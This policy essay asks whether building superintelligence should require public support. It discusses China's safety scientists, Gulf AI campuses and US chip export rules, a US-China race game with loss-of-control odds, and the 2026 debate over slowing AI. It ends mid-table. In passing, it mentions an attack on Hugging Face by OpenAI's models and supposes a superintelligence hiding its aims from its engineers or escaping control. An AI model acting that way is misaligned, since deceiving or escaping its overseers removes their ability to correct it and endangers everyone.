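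Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and little of it went to causes that officials had not already approved. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety alone. China's largest safety institutions are government bodies or depend on government backing, and safety is not their only work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, but also builds its own models. A young researcher with an unpopular idea about superintelligence would have few places to pursue it until officials decided it mattered.

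Dependence on the state doesn't make the warnings insincere. Zeng signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the later statement on extinction more than a year before the Party's leadership formally made AI safety supervision a policy goal in July 2024. Western researchers have patrons too. The signatories in Shanghai included an Anthropic employee and an adviser to xAI, and ChinaTalk expects the next wave of Western safety funding to come from fortunes made at Anthropic and OpenAI. But a Western researcher who loses one funder can look for another with different interests, while most Chinese funders answer to the same Party.

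Selection is a harder problem than funding. If the authorities can decide which scientists get institutes, travel abroad and meet officials, they do not need to tell Yao what to think. A scientist who thought the Party's leaders could not be trusted with superintelligence would be unlikely to chair a national committee. The Beijing red lines forbid AI systems to seek power for themselves, but they do not forbid governments to use AI to increase their power over their own people. The signatories may have left this out from caution about the hosts. But Western scientists signed too, and the meeting was about catastrophic risks, so they may all have considered the subject outside its scope.

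A similar doubt applies to the most recent dialogue, held in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang signed a text mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, with loss of control as a further challenge ahead. Chinese security officials also worry about cyberattacks, so the scientists may have been moving towards what officials find acceptable. They may also have picked the most urgent danger, since according to the text, groups with little technical skill could gain some of a state's hacking abilities within a year.

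The way Chinese scientists are selected and funded is less reason to doubt their warnings than it would be to doubt their reassurances. Chinese leaders want rapid progress in AI, so a scientist gains little by warning against it, except perhaps a place at international meetings. If the same scientists announced that superintelligence was safe just as the state was preparing to build it, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had changed or the scientists had come under pressure. Outsiders would need to see the evidence and hear from Chinese scientists who disagreed.

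## Gulf monarchies that host frontier computing

The most advanced AI in the Persian Gulf belongs mostly to American companies, while local rulers supply land, electricity and money. In China, by contrast, scientists can at least warn their own government about Chinese AI. If an American company trained a superintelligence in Abu Dhabi, the public buy-in condition might require support from Americans, people in the UAE, or everyone on Earth.

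### Abu Dhabi and Neom in late 2026

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres on 26 square kilometres near the city of Abu Dhabi, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

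Little of this computing capacity is ready. In August an executive at Khazna, the data-centre company working on the Abu Dhabi campus, said that builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt (MW) buildings and that customers would get the capacity this year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). Officials had promised 500 MW by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), but other accounts put the figure at 200 MW. In late October The National reported that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

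Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the kingdom's main AI company. According to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, Humain has 100 MW under construction at Neom, a new city on the Red Sea. Humain also plans to install about 27,000 Nvidia chips elsewhere in the kingdom or at sites it has not named, starting with about 6,000 in late 2026.

| | UAE-US AI Campus | Humain |
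|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | G42, under Sheikh Tahnoun | Saudi sovereign wealth fund |
| Main users so far | OpenAI and its partners | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, for up to 50 MW at Neom |
| Planned power | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 360 MW at Neom; up to 84 MW in a programme with Nvidia |
| Next capacity due | 200 MW by the end of 2026 | 14 MW with Nvidia from late 2026; Neom from late 2027 |
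| US licences for advanced chips | Approved users don't need them | Still needed |

Both countries depend on American chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a US rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, still requires an export licence for advanced chips sent to the UAE unless every user is on an approved list. UAE government agencies are on the list, but state-owned companies don't qualify automatically. The list also includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. G42 and its cloud business, Core42, are approved only until 6 April 2027, by which time they must become American companies or apply to stay on the list.

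In return for this access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, as Reuters reports, and to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department had authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

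These sites are also military targets. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iran fired on Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its location near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Sources told Reuters that the UAE would probably spread the project's later phases across the country, put some facilities underground and add air defences. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Neom is much farther from Iran, but the Houthi movement in Yemen, an Iranian ally, has fired missiles at Israel, which is farther from Yemen than Neom is.

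### Four publics with a claim to be asked

Suppose an American company wants to train a superintelligence in Abu Dhabi, and an Emirati state fund offers to pay for it. The buy-in condition could require support from the public in the developer's home country, the host state (where the computers are), or the investors' state, or from everyone exposed to the danger. The figures below are invented, and the example counts a simple majority as "strong" support.

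| Whose support the condition requires | In favour | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's home public: Americans | 35% | Nothing, in Abu Dhabi or in Texas |
| Host state's public: everyone living in the UAE | 44% | Look for another host |
| Host state's public: Emirati citizens only | 80% | Train the model in Abu Dhabi |
| Investors' public: Emirati citizens | 80% | Take the fund's money |
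| Everyone exposed: the world's population | 40% | Nothing, anywhere |

Attaching the condition to the developer's home country is practical because American law can reach an American company's managers and most of its engineers. But a company can change nationality. If G42 became an American company to keep its chips, it would need support for its models from the American public instead of the Emirati public, even though its engineers and machines had not moved. A laboratory that stayed Emirati would never need Americans' support.

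The host state's public has its own reason to be consulted. If the company trained its model in Abu Dhabi, people living near Al Dhafra would face the threat of Iranian missiles in addition to whatever danger the model posed to them and to people in Texas. A company may also train a model in one country and run it in three others, all of which would then be host states. The condition would need to be met in each of them before the company ran the model there.

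Investors are the easiest to replace. If Emiratis refused, the company could borrow in Tokyo or New York. If it had shareholders in forty countries, somebody would have to decide how large a stake gave a country's public a say. The host and the investors' state are the same in this example, but a Norwegian fund could have paid for the Abu Dhabi project instead. Norwegians would then have some right to decide what happened to their savings, but it is hard to see why their approval should allow the project to endanger Emiratis.

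Each of these publics can permit only the use of what it controls. Emiratis can offer their land and their state's money, and Americans can let an American company take part, but neither public can accept the risk for everyone else, and neither could Rawls's Kazanistan. Asking everyone exposed to the risk follows the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It also best fits the drafters' concern about extinction and gives the same answer wherever the company builds. The other publics could still refuse a project for their own reasons, even if most of the world approved.

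### Who counts as the Emirati public

The UAE has a little over 11 million residents, and most estimates put citizens at roughly one in ten. The government last published a count of citizens for 2010, when there were about 948,000 in a population of some 8.3 million. Citizens are a narrow majority in Saudi Arabia, where foreigners made up 44% of the 35.3 million residents in 2024, according to the kingdom's statistics authority.

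The UAE results in the table depend on whether foreign residents are counted. They assume that 80% of one million citizens and 40% of ten million foreign residents are in favour, which makes 4.8 million supporters out of 11 million people, or 44%. A government that wanted the project could ask only citizens and report 80% support, even though most people in the country did not support it.

A Gulf state would have reasons to ask only its citizens whether they support building superintelligence. Most states limit national votes to citizens, and many foreign workers came for a few years on a contract. Unlike the poor peasant in Hume's argument about consent, an Indian engineer in Dubai can usually go home. But returning to India would not protect him from a superintelligence. If the condition applied only to the host state and the host asked only citizens, he would have no say in either country.

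In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a democracy may not keep guest workers permanently under its laws without offering them citizenship. He compared such a country to a family with live-in servants. He was writing about democracies, where citizens govern the workers, but in the UAE neither group governs. His argument is still a reason against letting one million citizens accept a risk on behalf of the ten million non-citizens who live among them.

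Even citizens have only advisory institutions. In 2023, the electoral list for the UAE's Federal National Council included about 399,000 people, less than 4% of the country's residents. Saudi Arabia's appointed Consultative Assembly reviews draft laws and can propose them. Saudis last voted for local councils in 2015. Rulers in both countries also receive petitioners at a *majlis*, a traditional gathering. The Saudi Basic Law opens the king's *majlis* to citizens and to anyone with a grievance, so a foreign worker could in principle complain there about a data centre. At best, these arrangements resemble Rawls's benevolent absolutism more than his decent consultation hierarchy.

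Objecting can also be dangerous. In 2011, 133 Emiratis signed a petition asking for a fully elected council with real legislative powers. Two years later a court convicted 69 people, including several of the signatories, of plotting against the government. A foreigner usually risks less time in prison but can lose her job and her right to stay. A pollster who found strong support for superintelligence among citizens or foreigners would have good reason to doubt the figure.

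### Moving abroad to escape a refusal

If Americans refused to support superintelligence, an American company could try to build it in the Gulf. The company would need chips, power, a willing government and engineers prepared to move. The UAE could supply the government and, in time, the power. Humain's first 14 MW of capacity will run about 6,000 Nvidia chips. At that ratio, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could run perhaps 86,000 of the same kind. That would be enough to continue serious research, though nobody knows whether it would be enough for superintelligence.

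The Gulf is less suitable for large training runs than its plans suggest. These runs work best with the chips close together, as The National points out, but the UAE may scatter its data centres to protect them from Iran. Scattered sites are better suited to answering users' questions than to training, and the governments have mostly advertised the campus for answering questions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented it as a base for fast services to nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometres.

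US licensing currently lets the largest companies take this route. OpenAI or Google can send advanced chips to its own operations in the UAE without asking permission for each shipment. A start-up founded by engineers to escape an American ban would not be on the list of approved companies, so it would have to apply for a license. The Commerce Department judges applications on national security and foreign policy grounds, including how well the applicant follows export rules. Public support for what the company plans to build is not one of the stated criteria. The department also issued the July rule without inviting public comment, as export control law allows, even though the rule made it easier for some of the world's leading AI developers to build abroad.

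The department could use the same powers to close the route, by taking a company off the list or by approving chips for running existing models but not for training larger ones. It would have to act early, because it could stop new shipments but could hardly collect chips already in Abu Dhabi. A company could also send a half-trained model there over the internet. A Biden administration rule would have required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

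Export controls would also not cover companies that stopped using American chips. Congress could cover more of them by prohibiting American companies and citizens from building superintelligence anywhere, much as the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibits them from bribing officials abroad. A company's foreign engineers could still continue the work under a new owner, but they would need a host country willing to buy Chinese chips and lose access to American ones. The UAE's ambassador in Washington has said that his country is "all in on American tech" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). He may have meant it, but he said it while the US government was still approving chip shipments to the UAE.

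A US requirement for public support could apply fairly well to American companies in Abu Dhabi if Congress wrote it to cover their work abroad. If it covered only data centres in the United States, it would mostly give companies a reason to leave.

### Whether hosting is only infrastructure

Companies could argue that a host state only rents out buildings and has no say over the models run in them. The terms for the Abu Dhabi campus partly support this view. The American and Emirati governments agreed to reserve the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and to check who uses it. If hosting were only a service, the host state's public would have a say over electricity, noise and the risk of missile attacks, but not over what the model could do.

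A host government has more control over a data centre than an ordinary landlord would, however, because it also runs the power grid, the police and the army. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand for electricity together. The ruler could cut the power halfway through a training run, or threaten to do so unless the company shared its model. The head of the government's Cyber Security Council has said that data centres must be "secured as sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He was talking about protecting them from attack, but a government that guards a site can also control who enters it.

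Saudi Arabia's oil industry is a precedent in the same region. American companies developed it, and the Saudi government then bought a quarter of the main producer, Aramco, in 1973 and the rest by 1980. The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company can demand generous terms before it builds, but afterward the host can ask for more because the company cannot move its investment elsewhere.

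The comparison is weaker for computing, because an oil field lasts for decades while AI chips become outdated within a few years. The host has to keep asking Washington for new ones, as G42's April 2027 deadline illustrates. The UAE also relies partly on American forces for its defence. If Sheikh Tahnoun seized a data centre, he would probably keep its chips but lose access to the next generation. That might still be worth it if the data centre held a finished superintelligence, so his bargaining power would be greatest when a project was about to succeed.

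Hosting has already given the UAE some access to the technology. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced that ADNOC would use OpenAI's models to plan production and manage its operations, and that Abu Dhabi's authorities agreed to use AI in public administration. These agreements do not give the UAE control of a frontier model, and ADNOC could have bought the service without a data centre nearby. The licence-free chips matter more, because a UAE government laboratory could use them to train its own models, subject to the remaining American restrictions on how buyers use them.

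The argument that hosting brings power is therefore stronger than the landlord argument, at least for a project close to success. But that power belongs to the rulers, who could use it to stop a superintelligence, demand a share in it or speed it up. The people living around the data centre would have no reliable way to influence that choice. Emirati approval of a project would show that Sheikh Tahnoun and his brother wanted it. An American company that cited this approval as public buy-in would be relying on its business partner's consent.

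## Does a buy-in condition tie the hands only of democracies?

An American company might move to Abu Dhabi to escape a refusal by the American public. A Chinese company has no need to move, because the Chinese public has no reliable way to refuse. If Americans rejected superintelligence and Congress enforced their decision everywhere, the main result might be that China built it first. This worry leads to the asymmetry argument against the buy-in condition:

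1. The condition restrains a state only if its public can refuse.
2. The public in some democracies would refuse, while China went ahead.
3. Whichever state goes ahead gains a decisive advantage over the others.
4. An authoritarian state with that advantage would be worse than a democracy that had built superintelligence without its people's consent.
5. So governments should reject the condition.

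Thompson often hears a shorter version about AI in general, that America can't slow down unless China does, that China won't, and that America therefore can't. Others have argued for the claims about advantage and regime. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January that AI will determine whether the United States and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" can lead in virtually every technology. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its makers wanted.

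### Who would stop and who would go on

China's leaders could ignore a public refusal, but they may have their own reasons to stop, since a ruler who loses control of a superintelligence also loses power. Xi has warned about this loss of control. Chan describes a more immediate scare, when an American security company used AI to develop an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users.

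So far, these fears have not slowed AI development in China. According to Chan, Chinese companies and policymakers think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, partly because China is short of computing power. They see little reason to slow down, and the companies are trying to speed up to catch American ones. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. Fear might restrain them later, but other governments could not safely plan on it.

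The condition doesn't currently restrain the United States either. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superintelligence held back until it was proven safe, but American companies have kept developing it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The American public has the means to refuse superintelligence, but its opposition won't bind anyone until Congress passes such a law.

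China is less certain to go ahead alone than the asymmetry argument assumes. Thompson mentions a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building artificial general intelligence. But Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. If the American companies stopped, these laboratories would have no leader to follow and might slow down too. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is especially large in the ability to push the frontier much further. But Chinese companies might try harder once they had a chance to take the lead.

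### The American lead

How long the United States could wait depends on the size of its lead over China. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Chan thinks the leading Chinese models are nearly as powerful as the best American ones, while Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, as illustrated by the figures in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) and Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026).

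| What is compared | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | American laboratories rarely more than 6–12 months ahead | Freedom Bunker, from Amodei |
| Computing power | The United States has 74% of the world's total | Kumari, from a White House report |
| Data centres | The United States has more than ten times as many as China | Bauschard |
| Engineering tasks | Some Chinese models can handle about 75% of those tracked, at about a fifth of the cost of American models | Kumari |
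| Downloads of open models from Hugging Face | 41% were of Chinese models last year, more than of American ones | Kumari |

The American lead is much clearer in computing than in finished models. If the United States has 74% of the world's computing power, China can have at most 26%, which gives the United States at least 2.8 times as much. If both countries devoted the same share of their computing to one training run and used equally efficient methods, a run that took 100 days in the United States would take at least 285 in China. Chinese companies have reduced this disadvantage by getting more work out of each chip. Beijing could also try to pool the country's chips in a single project, while several American companies divide theirs among competing projects.

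Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies' lead limits how far they can slow down, because Chinese projects could overtake American companies that slowed by more than their lead. He wants to widen the lead over the next three to five years through the export limits that Beijing resents, and by stopping chip smuggling and preventing Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely or stealing models.

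A lead of this size could allow a delay but not a lasting refusal. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, and Congress stops all work on superintelligence on 1 January so that Americans can vote on it on 1 June. If they vote yes, the companies can resume with four months of their lead left. If they vote no, China catches up on 1 October, and by Amodei's reasoning the companies would then have to resume despite the vote. The Statement's prohibition has no end date. The American lead is therefore a good answer to people who say that democracies don't have time to consult the public, but it doesn't help much if the public keeps saying no.

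### What the winner would gain

People who work on AI and national security speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", the idea that whoever builds superintelligence first would gain lasting dominance over everyone else. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes this as a common view among American policymakers and think tanks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, holds a strong form of it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment summarised Bessent's view to Thompson as the belief that a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient.

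Sheehan agreed that the two countries are in a real dilemma, but said specialists in nuclear security find that kind of advantage very hard to believe in. To disarm the United States, China would have to disable missiles in silos, submarines at sea and bombers at almost the same moment. If it missed a single submarine, it could lose several cities. China's leaders would have to trust a new and poorly understood system enough to take that risk.

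However, the specialists' experience comes from weapons and plans that people designed. A system that outperformed every human strategist and engineer might find a weakness that none of them had thought of. Nobody can test either claim in advance, so a decisive advantage is possible but too uncertain to be the sole basis for a policy.

Bauschard asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October, with no effect on the balance of power. He also points out that AI-driven drones, Amodei's example of how China could dominate democracies, require minerals, factories and engineers as well as a good model. But China is already strong in manufacturing and robotics, so a Chinese lead in models could be more dangerous than an American one.

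Staying ahead in the race could itself draw the United States into a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

Some people who warn of a Chinese lead have also profited from the warning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, he argued that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' evidence, but the danger may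 still be real.

### Whether the builder's regime would matter

In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. The argument is persuasive as long as whoever builds superintelligence stays in control of it. A government with superintelligence and no elections might never lose power, while voters in a democracy might still be able to correct the decision to build it later.

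But the asymmetry argument compares an authoritarian state with a democracy that has already ignored its own people on what may be its most important decision ever. A president or company head who controlled the superintelligence might not need to respect the next election either. People in other countries might still prefer a world that Americans dominated, though neither country's project would have asked them.

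If nobody stayed in control of a superintelligence, it would not matter who had built it. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes this point about Amodei's plan to begin with democratic countries, arguing that a catastrophic failure of control would harm coalition members and non-members alike. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of escaping human control whoever built it, the difference between Washington and Beijing would matter only in the other 50% of cases.

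One reply is that democracies would build superintelligence more carefully. Bauschard quotes Amodei's claim that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". A Chinese project might well be riskier, particularly since Chinese companies expect to rely on American safety research. But Amodei wrote his essay partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and he admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. That record gives little reason to be confident that American companies are careful. Bauschard also points out that Amodei worries about AI escaping control in most of the essay, yet assumes that it would obey the Chinese government.

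### A two-state race

A simple game shows how much depends on the chance of losing control. The United States and China each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or restrain themselves. The numbers are illustrative, with the American result first in each pair:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

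If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, both states get −10 instead.

Suppose China restrains itself and the United States races alone, with probability *p* of losing control. Racing is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*, on average. This is more than the 3 from joint restraint only if *p* is below 1 in 14, or about 7%. Above that, an American government that cared only about its own country would prefer to stop, even though it could win the race.

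Now suppose China races anyway and has a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States restrains itself, it has a 90% chance of getting 0 and a 10% chance of getting −10, for an average of −1. If it races too, and the total chance of disaster rises to *q*, its average is (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. That is worse than −1 when *q* is above 2/11, so the United States does better to stay out if joining the race would raise the chance of disaster from 10% to more than about 18%, even though China might win.

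If two racers each had an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of them would lose it is 19% (1 − 0.9²), which is just enough. The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of risk, along with the average result for a state that restrains itself and for one that races.

| Each racer's chance of losing control | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival races | Best choice |
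|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Restrain 3, race 3.30 | Restrain −0.50, race −0.07 | Race in either case |
| 8% | Restrain 3, race 2.88 | Restrain −0.80, race −0.69 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% | Restrain 3, race 2.60 | Restrain −1.00, race −1.09 | Restrain in either case |

At 5%, both states race and get −0.07 each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Sheehan considers real, and the asymmetry argument is most convincing here. At 8%, each state would stop if it could trust the other to stop. At 10%, a democracy whose public refused superintelligence would lose nothing by obeying, even if China ignored the condition.

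A preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models a more general race of this kind. The outcomes are similar, with one addition called Subversion, in which the leading state pauses and the trailing state speeds up to overtake it. In the simple game, this can happen when the two governments disagree about the danger. If Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and Beijing puts it at 5%, Washington will stop and Beijing will race, whether or not either holds elections. According to the preprint, Subversion ends when the trailing state comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. That would make Zeng Yi's warnings in the *People's Daily* more useful than another round of export controls. However, the Future of Life Institute also published the Statement and may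 have been hoping for such a result.

The results also depend heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. The game gives this outcome a payoff of 0, meaning bad but bearable. If Bessent is right about permanent subservience, −5 might be more accurate. Racing would then be the better reply to a racing rival unless each racer's own chance of losing control were above 6 in 11, or about 55%. Most of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who want to stop could come from how bad they think being left behind would be.

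The game leaves out a great deal. Real governments can watch each other and change course, and they can slow down without stopping. A state with a comfortable lead could use it to build more carefully, which would lower its chance of losing control. American companies are also racing one another, so a deal with China wouldn't end the competition. The game also leaves out the possibility of a war over Taiwan and the role of the public, since joint restraint is worth 3 whether the public demanded it or two leaders agreed to it on their own.

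### The 2026 argument over slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, another Washington think tank. In an essay that September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

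In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also says that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

President Trump rejected Anthropic's plan to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express reports that he also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was right. Chinese state media, by contrast, called the plan an attempt to blunt China's progress, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.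 The two sides were reacting to different parts of the plan, which would both slow American companies and deny China chips. The New Indian Express points out that these parts fit together awkwardly, because the United States would have to slow down and increase its lead at the same time.

Trump's objection is stronger against a slowdown by one company or country than against a slowdown that includes China. After Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, Freedom Bunker noted that Anthropic's rival Google had released four new models since mid-October. If Congress restrained all American companies equally, the slowdown would not put any of them behind the others, but they could still lose ground to Chinese companies.

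In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for a law to do this. He still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he instead suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models as an experiment.

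Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of models followed once AI was improving itself, as he assumed for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company should not set the speed of a race that Karpf thinks it is currently winning.

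None of these limits would depend on public support, so they leave out the Statement's buy-in condition. Amodei would have a qualified agency decide how capable a model may become before its safety has to improve, which is close to the Statement's safety condition but less strict. The public would deliberate while the companies kept building, and if it decided against superintelligence, nothing in his five principles for legislation would stop the companies.

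Gardels's worry is nearly the opposite of Trump's. He thinks open societies cannot control AI because they have no central institution with the authority to do it. Scientists' appeals have no effect, people suspect the companies of wanting a cartel, and the president dismisses the danger. The Chinese Communist Party, he argues, will firmly stop any superintelligence that threatens its rule. If he is right, the buy-in condition would not constrain democracies, because nobody could make American companies obey a public refusal.

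Recent events partly support Gardels. China suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide a few weeks after the breakdown in Wuhan, while the American response to Amodei's first essay consisted largely of promises by companies. But the US government has restricted chip exports since 2022 against the wishes of companies that wanted to sell, so it can restrain the industry when it chooses to. Gardels also conflates control over a company with control over its machines. The Party can quickly close a laboratory, but it would not know it needed to if a superintelligence had hidden its aims from the engineers who built it.

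### Unilateral, reciprocal and collective conditions

The asymmetry argument assumes that the condition would bind a democracy whatever its rivals did. The Statement doesn't specify this, and the condition could take at least three forms. A unilateral condition binds a state regardless of what others do. A reciprocal condition binds it only while its rivals are verifiably restrained too. A collective condition is a single prohibition for everyone that lasts until the world's people support lifting it.

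| Version | If Americans refuse but China goes ahead | If Americans approve but nobody has freely asked the Chinese public |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | The United States stays out and may fall behind | The United States may build |
| Reciprocal | The United States may build despite the refusal | The United States may build, and China is free to do so too |
| Collective | China is breaking the rule, and other states have to respond | Nobody may build |

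The asymmetry argument directly undermines only the unilateral version. Even that version can make sense if the danger is high enough, as in the bottom row of the risk table. A government that put the chance of losing control at 10% should stay out of the race for its own sake, even without a treaty.

A reciprocal condition avoids the argument that only democracies would be bound, because China's leaders would only have to stop development, not hold a free vote or an honest poll. Scott Alexander, another writer on AI, had asked whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and thezvi would like Amodei to answer. If Amodei said yes, his disagreement with the Statement would be mostly about China. thezvi suspects that he would say no for reasons other than China, because he also expects great benefits from AI and believes that it can be built safely.

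The drawback of reciprocity is that the American public's refusal would be binding only as long as China's leaders cooperated. If 100 million Americans voted against superintelligence and Beijing approved one secret training run, Washington would be free to build it anyway once it found out. Amodei's limit works similarly, except that American companies would restrain themselves first and resume when their lead ran out.

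China also has little reason to accept a freeze at today's level, which would keep it behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to permanent second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. But if Chinese companies could keep improving until they caught up, Americans would have to give up the lead that makes them willing to wait.

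A collective condition is the fairest to everyone who would share the danger. But any doubt about what Chinese people want would then delay every country, and the Chinese government could keep the prohibition in force everywhere by refusing to allow an honest count of public support.

A democracy could respect its public's refusal without waiting for a global agreement. Congress could prohibit building superintelligence for as long as China does the same, and publish what evidence of China's compliance it would accept. Beijing would then know that its own ban would keep the American one in force.

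## Agreements between democratic and authoritarian states

Democratic and authoritarian governments can restrain each other if each can see what the other does. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles on both sides. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which was certain to approve the treaty, ratified it for the Soviet Union. Inspectors from each country then watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in all by 1991, and could do so without knowing what Soviet citizens thought of the treaty.

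An agreement on superintelligence could work in the same way. Every state would accept the same limit on AI training, with the United States consenting through a vote in Congress and China through a decision of its top leaders. Inspectors would check each state's conduct, which is easier to observe in a closed autocracy than public opinion. For example, they could detect a large data centre by its power use and heat, even where people are unwilling to tell pollsters what they think.

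This would also be consistent with the Statement, which requires public buy-in to lift the prohibition but not to impose it, so the difficulty would arise only when someone wanted to end the ban.

### Bargaining at two levels

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also has to get the result approved at home. He called the terms that a side could get approved its "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

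Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many surprise inspections a year each may make of the other's data centres. China will accept up to 60. The American president wants as many as possible but would settle for 20. If the negotiators always split the difference, the result depends on who else has to approve the deal in Washington:

| Who decides in Washington | Fewest inspections acceptable | Overlap with China's limit of 60 | Result |
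|---|---|---|---|
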